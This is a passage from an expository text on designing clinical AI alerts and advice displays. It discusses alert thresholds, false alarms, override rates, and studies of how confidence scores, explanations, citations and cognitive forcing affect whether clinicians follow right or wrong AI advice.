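An alert about a real problem is a hit, and an alert about a harmless case is a false alarm. Silence about a real problem is a miss, and silence about a harmless case is a correct rejection. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, uses these outcomes to distinguish between a device's threshold and its sensitivity, which is how well it tells real problems from harmless cases. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both takes better data or a better model.

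Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory applies equally to a person, a machine, or the two together, so designers can measure all three on a common scale. The classical version sorts every case into problem or no problem. This works poorly when two aircraft pass just outside the legal minimum distance, because a controller would still want to watch them. The fuzzy version lets a case count as a problem to some degree.

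The share of alerts that are correct, or positive predictive value, depends on the base rate *b*. Let *H* be the share of real problems that trigger an alert and *F* the share of harmless cases that do. Among *N* cases there are *N* × *b* × *H* hits and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F* false alarms, so

positive predictive value = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Suppose a prescribing system checks 10,000 orders, of which 100 contain a real problem, and the hospital can choose between two settings.

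| | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| The same share if only 10 orders had a problem | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| The same share if 500 orders had a problem | 33.3% | 80.8% |

Setting A flags only a tenth of the harmless orders, but there are 99 harmless orders for every dangerous one, so most of its alerts are false. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman, Peter Hancock and Olu Olofinboba likewise argued that even a very sensitive collision warning device for cars will mostly give false alarms, because imminent collisions are so rare. They wanted designers to take the base rate into account when setting the threshold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cites their work in its 2003 design standard, which recommends telling users that false alarms are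 inevitable when the problem is rare.

### The standard cost rule

The usual way to choose a threshold is to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a real problem, *C*<sub>FA</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub>, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>M</sub>. The system should therefore give an alert when

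*p* > *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>).

If a missed interaction is 99 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1 percent. In the prescribing example, moving from setting B to setting A catches 15 more problems and adds 891 false alarms, or about 59 for each extra problem caught. By this rule, the hospital should choose A if a miss is more than 59 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when a miss could lead to serious muscle damage and a false alarm takes only a few seconds.

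The rule works for a device that acts by itself, or for a person who heeds every alert, but it fails when people respond less to a system that alerts too often. A false alarm then takes the doctor seconds to dismiss and also makes the doctor less likely to act on the next correct alert.

### Adding the operator's response

Let *r* be the share of correct alerts that operators act on, and *u* the share of the remaining problems that they find unaided. The share of all problems found is then

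*Hr* + *u*(1 − *Hr*).

The response rates in the next table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 95 | 80 |
| Assumed share that operators act on | 50% | 90% |
| Problems found through alerts | 47.5 | 72 |
| Remaining problems | 52.5 | 28 |
| Found unaided, at an assumed 40% | 21 | 11.2 |
| Total found | 68.5 | 83.2 |

Setting A detects more problems, but the hospital finds about 15 fewer when using it. Since it also produces ten times as many false alarms, no weighting of missed problems against false alarms could justify it under these assumptions. The hospital would find more problems with setting A only if operators acted on more than about 76 percent of its correct alerts, because 95 × *r* must exceed 72, where *r* is the share they act on. The 40 percent does not affect this comparison as long as it is the same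 for both settings.

A designer can apply the same reasoning without knowing every number. Lowering the threshold helps only if the proportional gain in hits outweighs the proportional fall in response. Setting A has 19 percent more hits than B, so response can fall by about 16 percent, from 90 to 76, before A loses its advantage.

### How people respond to false alarms

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automatic alarm and the person who monitors it as a single detection system. The alarm's threshold determines which cases reach the person, who has other work and applies their own threshold. The best threshold for the alarm alone is therefore not generally the best for the pair.

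James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, while just under 10 percent answered nearly all or nearly none. If operators in the prescribing example matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, they would find 45 problems with setting A and 61 with setting B, compared with 40 with no system.

People respond to alarms very differently when they can check them. In 2014 Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had participants run a simulated chemical plant while the share of correct alarms varied from 10 to 90 percent. Most participants who could not check the alarms followed almost all of them or, when half or fewer were correct, ignored almost all. Participants who could look up the underlying readings ignored far fewer, but they began ignoring alarms again when the researchers gave them more work. A doctor may therefore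 ignore alerts on a busy day that they would check on a quiet one.

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, argued that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. On this view, a low threshold has an advantage that the worked example leaves out, because it makes silence more trustworthy. Under setting A, about one silent case in 1,800 contains a problem, compared with about one in 490 under setting B. If operators took silence as an all-clear and found none of the unflagged problems, the totals would be 66.5 for A and 75.2 for B, and A would need a response rate of only 65 percent to match B.

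Later work found that compliance and reliance are not independent. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported in 2007 that false alarms reduced both. Students in a flight simulation used one of two aids that were each right 60 percent of the time. One flagged every problem but also 80 percent of the harmless cases, and the other never gave a false alarm but missed 80 percent of the problems. Performance with the aid that gave false alarms was more than two standard deviations worse than with no aid, on both measures that the FAA's researchers later extracted. With the aid that missed problems, performance was not significantly different from performance with no aid on either measure.

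Professionals do not always behave this way. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 conflict alerts from five US air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, yet they found little sign that false alarms made controllers ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers had often started to resolve the conflict before the alert appeared. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert quickly. A doctor facing an unfamiliar drug interaction usually cannot. Designers should therefore measure how people respond to alerts in the intended workplace rather than rely on laboratory results.

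### How reliable an aid must be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid stops helping. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at a reliability of 70 percent, with a confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent. Designers have often quoted 70 percent as a minimum.

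In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the exercise for the FAA with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable link between positive predictive value and the benefit of an aid. This rules out a universal minimum for the share of correct alerts. It doesn't refute the worked example, because the studies differed greatly in their tasks and in how easily people could check the aid.

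Reliability is also a poor measure when problems are rare, because it counts every correct rejection as a success. In the prescribing example, setting A is 90 percent reliable and setting B almost 99 percent, but a system that never gave an alert would be 99 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software easily passed their 65 percent mark when they counted a large set of harmless aircraft pairs, but fell well short when they counted none.

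How much people depend on an aid does not closely match how useful it is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, when they would do better to ignore it. But in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people disregarded good advice from a sensitive aid, and their performance was close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests one explanation from earlier research, that people shift their own threshold towards the aid's judgement, but not far enough. Raising the share of correct alerts therefore won't by itself ensure that people use them well.

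### What override rates show

Hospital doctors override most drug interaction alerts. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports override rates from 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. It also describes a large academic medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of which were later judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 percent fewer alerts. If the remaining dozen per admission included all of the roughly four significant ones, a third of the alerts were significant, up from one in twelve.

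*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss correct alerts along with false ones. A high override rate does not prove that this is happening, because an override is an error only if the advice was right for that patient and the clinician did nothing else about the risk.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 60 percent. In 650 of those overrides, they selected a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient as their reason. These are sensible responses to one high reading, although selecting a reason doesn't prove that the doctor followed through. Some doctors also wrote that the patient could not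 tolerate the recommended drug, or that another physician was responsible.

Other overrides reflect what doctors know about a patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall, including 4 percent of those in emergency care and 52 percent of those in family and internal medicine. Past use of these drugs made a larger difference, with doctors overriding 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken them before and about 4 percent for the others. Many doctors probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which is relevant but does not prove that another course is safe. The low override rate in emergency care is not necessarily a good sign, since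 doctors in a hurry may have accepted wrong advice.

Some alerts have faults that changing the threshold would not fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis of depression on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for the admission. Another prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished the preceding step.

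Doctors disagree about which of the alerts they override most are safe to remove. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 review, describes a machine-learning model that predicted overrides with 91 to 96 percent accuracy. But where doctors override nine alerts in ten, predicting an override every time would be 90 percent accurate. The overrides such a model predicts may also include correct alerts that doctors dismiss out of fatigue. To find out which overrides are errors, a hospital has to review a sample of them against what happened to the patients.

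### The most accurate model and the best team

The threshold determines how a hospital uses a model, but a similar conflict arises earlier, when developers train the model. They usually aim for the highest accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the most accurate model may not produce the best results when a person works with it.

They assume that the person either accepts a recommendation or does the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and doing the task alone costs *λ* points of effort. If the person is right with probability *a*, a rational person accepts the recommendation when the model's confidence is at least

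*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*).

For a person who is always right, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the confidence threshold is 75 percent. Below it, the person does the work anyway, so the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. A model that gets more of them wrong could still be more useful if it were right and confident in more of the cases where the person accepts its answer.

Bansal and colleagues retrained two types of model on six datasets to maximise the team's expected score. The expected score rose in ten of the twelve combinations, usually while accuracy fell. For a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, the score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points from 88.1 percent. But the expected score is higher when a model is more confident in the right answer. When they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the score fell for both types of model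 on all four real-world datasets and rose only on artificial data. On one set of credit applications, the retrained model had low confidence in all its predictions, so the person had to do all the work.

No people took part in the study, and its calculations assume that everyone is rational and equally accurate on every case. They show that people can do worse with the most accurate model than with a less accurate one, but not that this is common or that developers can reliably train a model that helps people more.

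A later experiment with real participants supports the idea. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) asked people to identify pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. They trained one model in the usual way and another to focus on pictures people felt unsure about. Their analysis covers 130 participants.

| | Standard model | Model trained for people's uncertainty |
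|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all pictures | 73% | 67% |
| Person with model, all pictures | 68% | 75% |
| Person with model, objects | 82% | 86% |
| Person with model, dogs | 55% | 64% |

The second model was much worse at recognising objects, but people could do that themselves and mostly ignored its mistakes. Mahmood and colleagues had stopped training both models early, because fully trained models would have been so accurate that people could add little. Their result therefore applies to tasks where the person and the model are about equally good and the person knows when to doubt their own answer.

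Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, add that people may lose trust in a model that contradicts them when they feel confident, and then ignore it when they need it. They propose switching between a model that agrees with people on cases they feel sure about and one that specialises in the rest. In simulations built on human data, this raised team accuracy by up to 9 percent over a standard model, although both specialist models were less accurate than the standard one. The simulations assume that confident people ignore advice anyway, so agreeing with them does no harm. In a hospital, however, the most valuable alert may be one that warns a doctor who is confident and wrong, and this design could suppress it.

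### When more false alarms are better

It makes sense to tolerate false alarms when people can reject them quickly and finding a missed problem takes much longer. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professionals marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. A third worked without AI, a third with a "restrained" system that suggested only likely faces, and a third with a "zealous" system that also suggested doubtful faces. Deleting a false suggestion took two clicks, even if it ran through many frames, while adding a missing face could require adjusting a box frame by frame.

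People took an average of 1.05 hours per half-minute video when working alone, 0.91 hours with the restrained system and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. They also missed fewer faces with the zealous system than with the restrained one. When the researchers later removed the AI, the people who had used the restrained system were slower than both other groups and missed more faces than those who had used the zealous one. They may have come to accept the restrained system's incomplete results as good enough.

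The zealous system also used tracking software that the researchers had designed for human reviewers, so its lower threshold does not explain the whole difference. More than four in five of the zealous system's suggestions were correct, compared with fewer than one in ten alerts under setting A. The annotators' only task was to check faces, whereas a prescribing alert interrupts a doctor who is doing something else.

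### Graded alerts, grouping and local thresholds

A system can interrupt the user for probable and serious problems, list less certain ones at the side of the screen, and only record the rest. The collision avoidance device in airliners grades its alerts by time, giving a traffic advisory before a resolution advisory. An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics uses traffic-light colours for its alerts.

In the prescribing example, the system could interrupt doctors for setting B's 179 alerts and list the other 906 that setting A would add without interrupting. If doctors still act on 90 percent of the correct interruptions and on 20 percent of the 15 real problems in the list, they would find 85 problems, compared with 83.2 under setting B alone. Most of the benefit comes from interrupting less often. The list would help doctors find fewer than two more problems among its 906 entries, so it may be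 worth keeping only if a pharmacist has time to go through it.

Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. Robert Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that alarms with four levels of likelihood helped more than simple ones only when the participants' other task was difficult, but they tested only six students. Xu and colleagues labelled suggestions "certain" or "uncertain" in their pilot studies, but dropped the labels because they confused the annotators. Each grade should call for a different action, such as stopping the order or checking it at the end of the clinic, because a label that only describes the software's confidence gives the user one more thing to interpret.

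Grouping related alerts reduces interruptions without changing what the system detects. If one new drug interacts with three others, the doctor can receive one message that names all three and puts the most dangerous first. When one fault sets off a series of alarms, the FAA's standard recommends that the system identify the first alarm, which may point to the cause. This would have helped the crew of Qantas Flight 32, who faced a long series of alerts after one engine broke apart. But a group can hide a serious alert among trivial ones, so the order matters. A system can also avoid repetition by recording that the doctor has already dealt with an alert for this patient and raising it again only if the dose or the patient's condition changes.

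Local thresholds are necessary because base rates differ. With setting A, a third of alerts would be correct in a specialist clinic where 5 percent of orders have a problem, but fewer than one in a hundred would be correct where 0.1 percent do. A hospital can start by running the software in shadow mode and counting the hits and false alarms that several thresholds would produce in each department. It then needs the response rate, which it can measure only after doctors start seeing the alerts. A small clinic may wait years to collect 100 real problems, so it will have to pool its data with similar clinics. For the few interactions that could kill a patient, the hospital should set a minimum detection rate that no department can lower to remove unpopular alerts.

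## Presenting advice so that users can judge it

After a hospital decides when its software should interrupt a doctor, it has to decide what the doctor will see. A good display helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If a display raises the share of right advice that people accept (*h* in the formula for good decisions) from 70 to 80 percent, but also raises the share of wrong advice they accept (*f*) from 40 to 50 percent, people comply more but are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

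This failure is easy to miss because average accuracy can still rise. If 80 percent of the advice is right, the share of good decisions rises from 68 to 74 percent. For a group of patients for whom only 30 percent of the advice is right, that share falls from 63 to 59 percent. Designers should therefore measure *h* and *f* separately. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that trust, reliance and acceptance are poor measures of clinical AI because they often fail to capture when it is useful to clinicians.

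### Confidence scores and the record on similar cases

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The scores are well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 80 percent are right, and likewise for other scores. A record on similar cases shows how often the system was right on past cases like the current one.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these displays with simpler ones. In the study, 272 US adults recruited online read profiles of real Californians and predicted whether each earned more than $80,000. A control group worked alone. Four other groups saw the predictions of a model that was right 80 percent of the time, with varying information about its performance. Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had answered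 correctly.

To produce the record, the researchers trained a second model to group cases by where the first one tended to fail. For each case, participants saw the first model's accuracy in that case's group next to its overall accuracy of 80 percent. The first model was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. In four of these, the confidence score and the record were both below 80 percent, which gave a useful warning. In the other four, both were misleadingly high.

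The table shows the mean scores. It also shows the odds of following the model, relative to people who saw only its prediction.

| What participants saw | Mean score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low number | Odds of following wrong advice, high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
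| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Only the groups shown a confidence score or a record did significantly better than people working alone. Stating the overall accuracy seems to have raised acceptance of right and wrong advice about equally, although the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. The score and the record helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice that came with a low number. But when wrong advice came with a high number, people followed it more often than if they had seen no number. The usefulness of either display therefore depends on how accurate its numbers are, and a hospital should check them on its own patients.

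*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this study to make recommendations for clinical software. It correctly says that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. But its conclusion that the record on similar cases helped, especially when the AI was "wrong but confident", is misleading. Confidence scores helped about as much overall, and in the wrong-but-confident cases people were more likely to follow the bad advice when they saw the record than when they had no information. The record seems to have done less harm in those cases than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public predicting incomes, so applying the results to doctors is an extrapolation.

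Showing people a model's probabilities does not always help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw the model's probabilities scored 47.0 percent, and those who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent. Language models can also express doubt in words. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which this reduced reliance, though that is an improvement only if people mainly stop relying on wrong answers.

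A system can also show the similar cases themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a display that retrieves chest X-rays with the same diagnosis for the clinician to compare with the current one. The display improved clinicians' accuracy, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their decision. Radiologists can use their training to judge the retrieved X-rays, whereas they have to take a percentage on trust.

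### What physicians learned from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experienced users learn a system's weaknesses by seeing how its advice turns out. It reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

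The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
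|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the classification look right. At these treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. A physician could detect the error only by comparing the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. That was hard because the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

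This explanation does not work for the second experiment. Recovery there did not depend on treatment, but the physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" group. Their belief that a useless drug worked may have had little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. No group saw the patients without classifications, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the AI from that of the high recovery rate.

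The task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. In a real clinic, they would have other evidence, but they would also wait weeks for outcomes and never learn some of them.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. Vinas and colleagues show that exposure can fail to teach this. The people predicting incomes learned after every case whether they had been right. The physicians learned only whether the patient had recovered, which did not reveal whether the classification was correct. When outcomes are this ambiguous, the system should compare them for the user. A table of recovery rates by classification and treatment would have shown the physicians nearly the same rates in both groups.

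### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Researchers have found that explanations can expose errors but can also make wrong answers sound reasonable. An explanation might expose an error by showing a doctor that an alert depends on a drug the patient no longer takes.

Some of the best results for explanations come from the LSAT experiment, in which the model answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. People who read the model's explanations scored 72.5 percent and were the only group to beat it, while people who read explanations by experts scored 55.5 percent. Those who read the model's explanations followed 89.2 percent of its right answers but corrected only 47.5 percent of its wrong ones.

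Explanations may also help doctors who are too sceptical. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in head scans. They lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was right in 80 percent of cases. They therefore had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. When the AI was right and marked the suspicious areas, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. This figure does not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the advice.

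Other experiments found that explanations mainly increased agreement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed more predictions overall, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, while the share of wrong advice they corrected stayed about the same (40.0 percent without explanations, 37.7 percent with them).

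Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which fluent explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 21 percent. Experienced physicians kept their accuracy, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more often. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently on the same research, adds that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. So the physicians may have resisted bad explanations without gaining much from good ones.

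Designers also cannot count on explanations to reveal a faulty model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased predictions with explanations. This shows that the explanations failed to reveal the bias, but not that they did harm, since the biased predictions alone could have misled the clinicians.

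Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether the user can check the explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This fits the LSAT result, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument. A marked area on a scan also shows a radiologist where to look. But a fluent paragraph about why a rash is probably harmless gives a layperson little to check.

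### Citations as evidence

Citations seem to give users an easy way to check advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

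| | No source seemed to support the model's answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The physician was wrong and the model right: adopted the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| The physician was right and the model wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had reason to check the sources. On questions that three of them rated, the model was right 92.9 percent of the time when a majority found a supporting source and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right abandoned their answer. That result rests on few cases, and the researchers did not assign supportive or unsupportive sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, designers can make misreading less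 likely by having the system open each source at the relevant passage and state which patients and doses it covers.

### Alternatives instead of one answer

An adviser can present several options, as the flight planner for airline pilots might have done with its routes. This keeps other possibilities in view, but a bare list does not help people choose among them. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues compared formats for a language model's advice to radiologists. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, increased the risk that the radiologists would follow a wrong suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance.

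Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe a more demanding format called evaluative AI. The system presents evidence for and against each hypothesis but recommends none. For a patient with chest pain, it might list which findings fit a heart attack, which fit a muscle strain, and which test would distinguish the two. The user then has to weigh the evidence instead of reacting to an answer. The system still selects the evidence, though. Reading it also takes longer, so the format suits a difficult diagnosis better than a routine prescription. Holmberg and colleagues argue for such designs on conceptual grounds and did not test them.

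### Time pressure and the pull of a number

Numerical advice can influence people who only partly accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate, markings of the detected cells and other explanations. In each round, they had only 10 seconds each for half of the images.

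The researchers measured how far people move towards advice. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

An expert who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.55. Averaging makes sense when the two estimates are independent and about equally good, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor.

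Even a partial move can change a decision. The study counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. If a sample has only 20 percent, an expert who moves to 30 percent will approve it, and the test may miss a mutation.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, while in 29 the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average with AI. The 7 percent understates how easily wrong advice misled experts, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between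 two attempts.

Time pressure seems to have made these reversals worse, but not more frequent. There were 19 in 280 estimates under each condition, with an average error of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, though each average comes from only 19 cases. Across all the estimates, the experts relied significantly more on the AI when they were short of time. A display that people can judge in a quiet test may therefore work less well in a busy laboratory.

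### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These steps reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues describe this trade-off as a central problem for designers.

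Forcing also takes time. At the hospital with 48 alerts per admission, an extra 20 seconds on each alert would have added 16 minutes per admission. If a hospital adds a step to every alert, doctors will probably learn to click through it. Such steps make more sense when kept for the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and the user can learn something by pausing.

What users are asked to think about also affects how much they overrely on advice. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, answered what-if questions about how the result would differ if a step changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two gave no clear advantage.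 Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have picked the less effective version.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

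Holmberg and colleagues point out that even when the system asks for the user's judgement first, the two still analyse the case separately, so the user has to make sense of a finished answer while attached to their own. Asking first can also make users agree less with correct advice, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. That is a problem where doctors already reject too much correct advice, as they did in the trial with head scans. Asking about the fact on which the advice depends may work better, because it gives the user a reason to accept the advice as well as to reject it.

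### The same alert written badly and well

Suppose again that a doctor prescribes clarithromycin to a patient whose record lists simvastatin. A poor alert might read:

> **Warning:** clarithromycin is unsafe for this patient. Prescribe doxycycline instead. AI confidence: 97%.

The doctor can only obey or refuse. Even the number is ambiguous, because it may mean that the software is 97 percent sure that the two drugs interact, which says nothing about whether the patient takes both. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

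> **Does this patient still take simvastatin?** The record lists it, last dispensed nine months ago. Together with clarithromycin it can cause serious muscle damage.
>
> **If yes,** choose another antibiotic or pause simvastatin during treatment. **If no,** prescribe clarithromycin and correct the record.
>
> In 36 of the last 120 alerts like this one at this clinic, the patient had stopped the listed drug. The software cannot see prescriptions from other clinics. *Open the guideline at the passage on this interaction.*

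| Change | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|
| The alert names simvastatin and the danger | Whether the warning applies to this patient and how serious it is |
| It gives the date of the last supply | Whether the record is likely to be out of date |
| It opens with a question | The fact that decides the matter, by asking the patient |
| It gives an action for each answer | Whether an allergy or another illness rules out one of the options |
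| A local record replaces the confidence score | How often this kind of alert has been wrong here, and why |
| It states what the software cannot see | Whether to ask about other medicines too |
| The link opens at the relevant passage | Whether the guideline supports the advice for this patient |

The better version is several times as long, and a doctor in a hurry may read only the first line. The question therefore comes first, and doctors could open the local record and the guideline if they want them. The clinic also has to record why doctors override these alerts so that it has figures to show. To test the new wording, the clinic should compare both versions for patients who still take simvastatin and for those who have stopped.

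## Fitting the system into daily work: an AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Even a well-worded alert is of little use if it appears after the patient has left for the pharmacy. Penda Health, a private chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, spent more than a year fitting an AI adviser into its clinicians' work. Its staff have described in detail what went wrong. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and complete a supervised year as interns. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe for patients of all ages, often without a senior colleague to ask.

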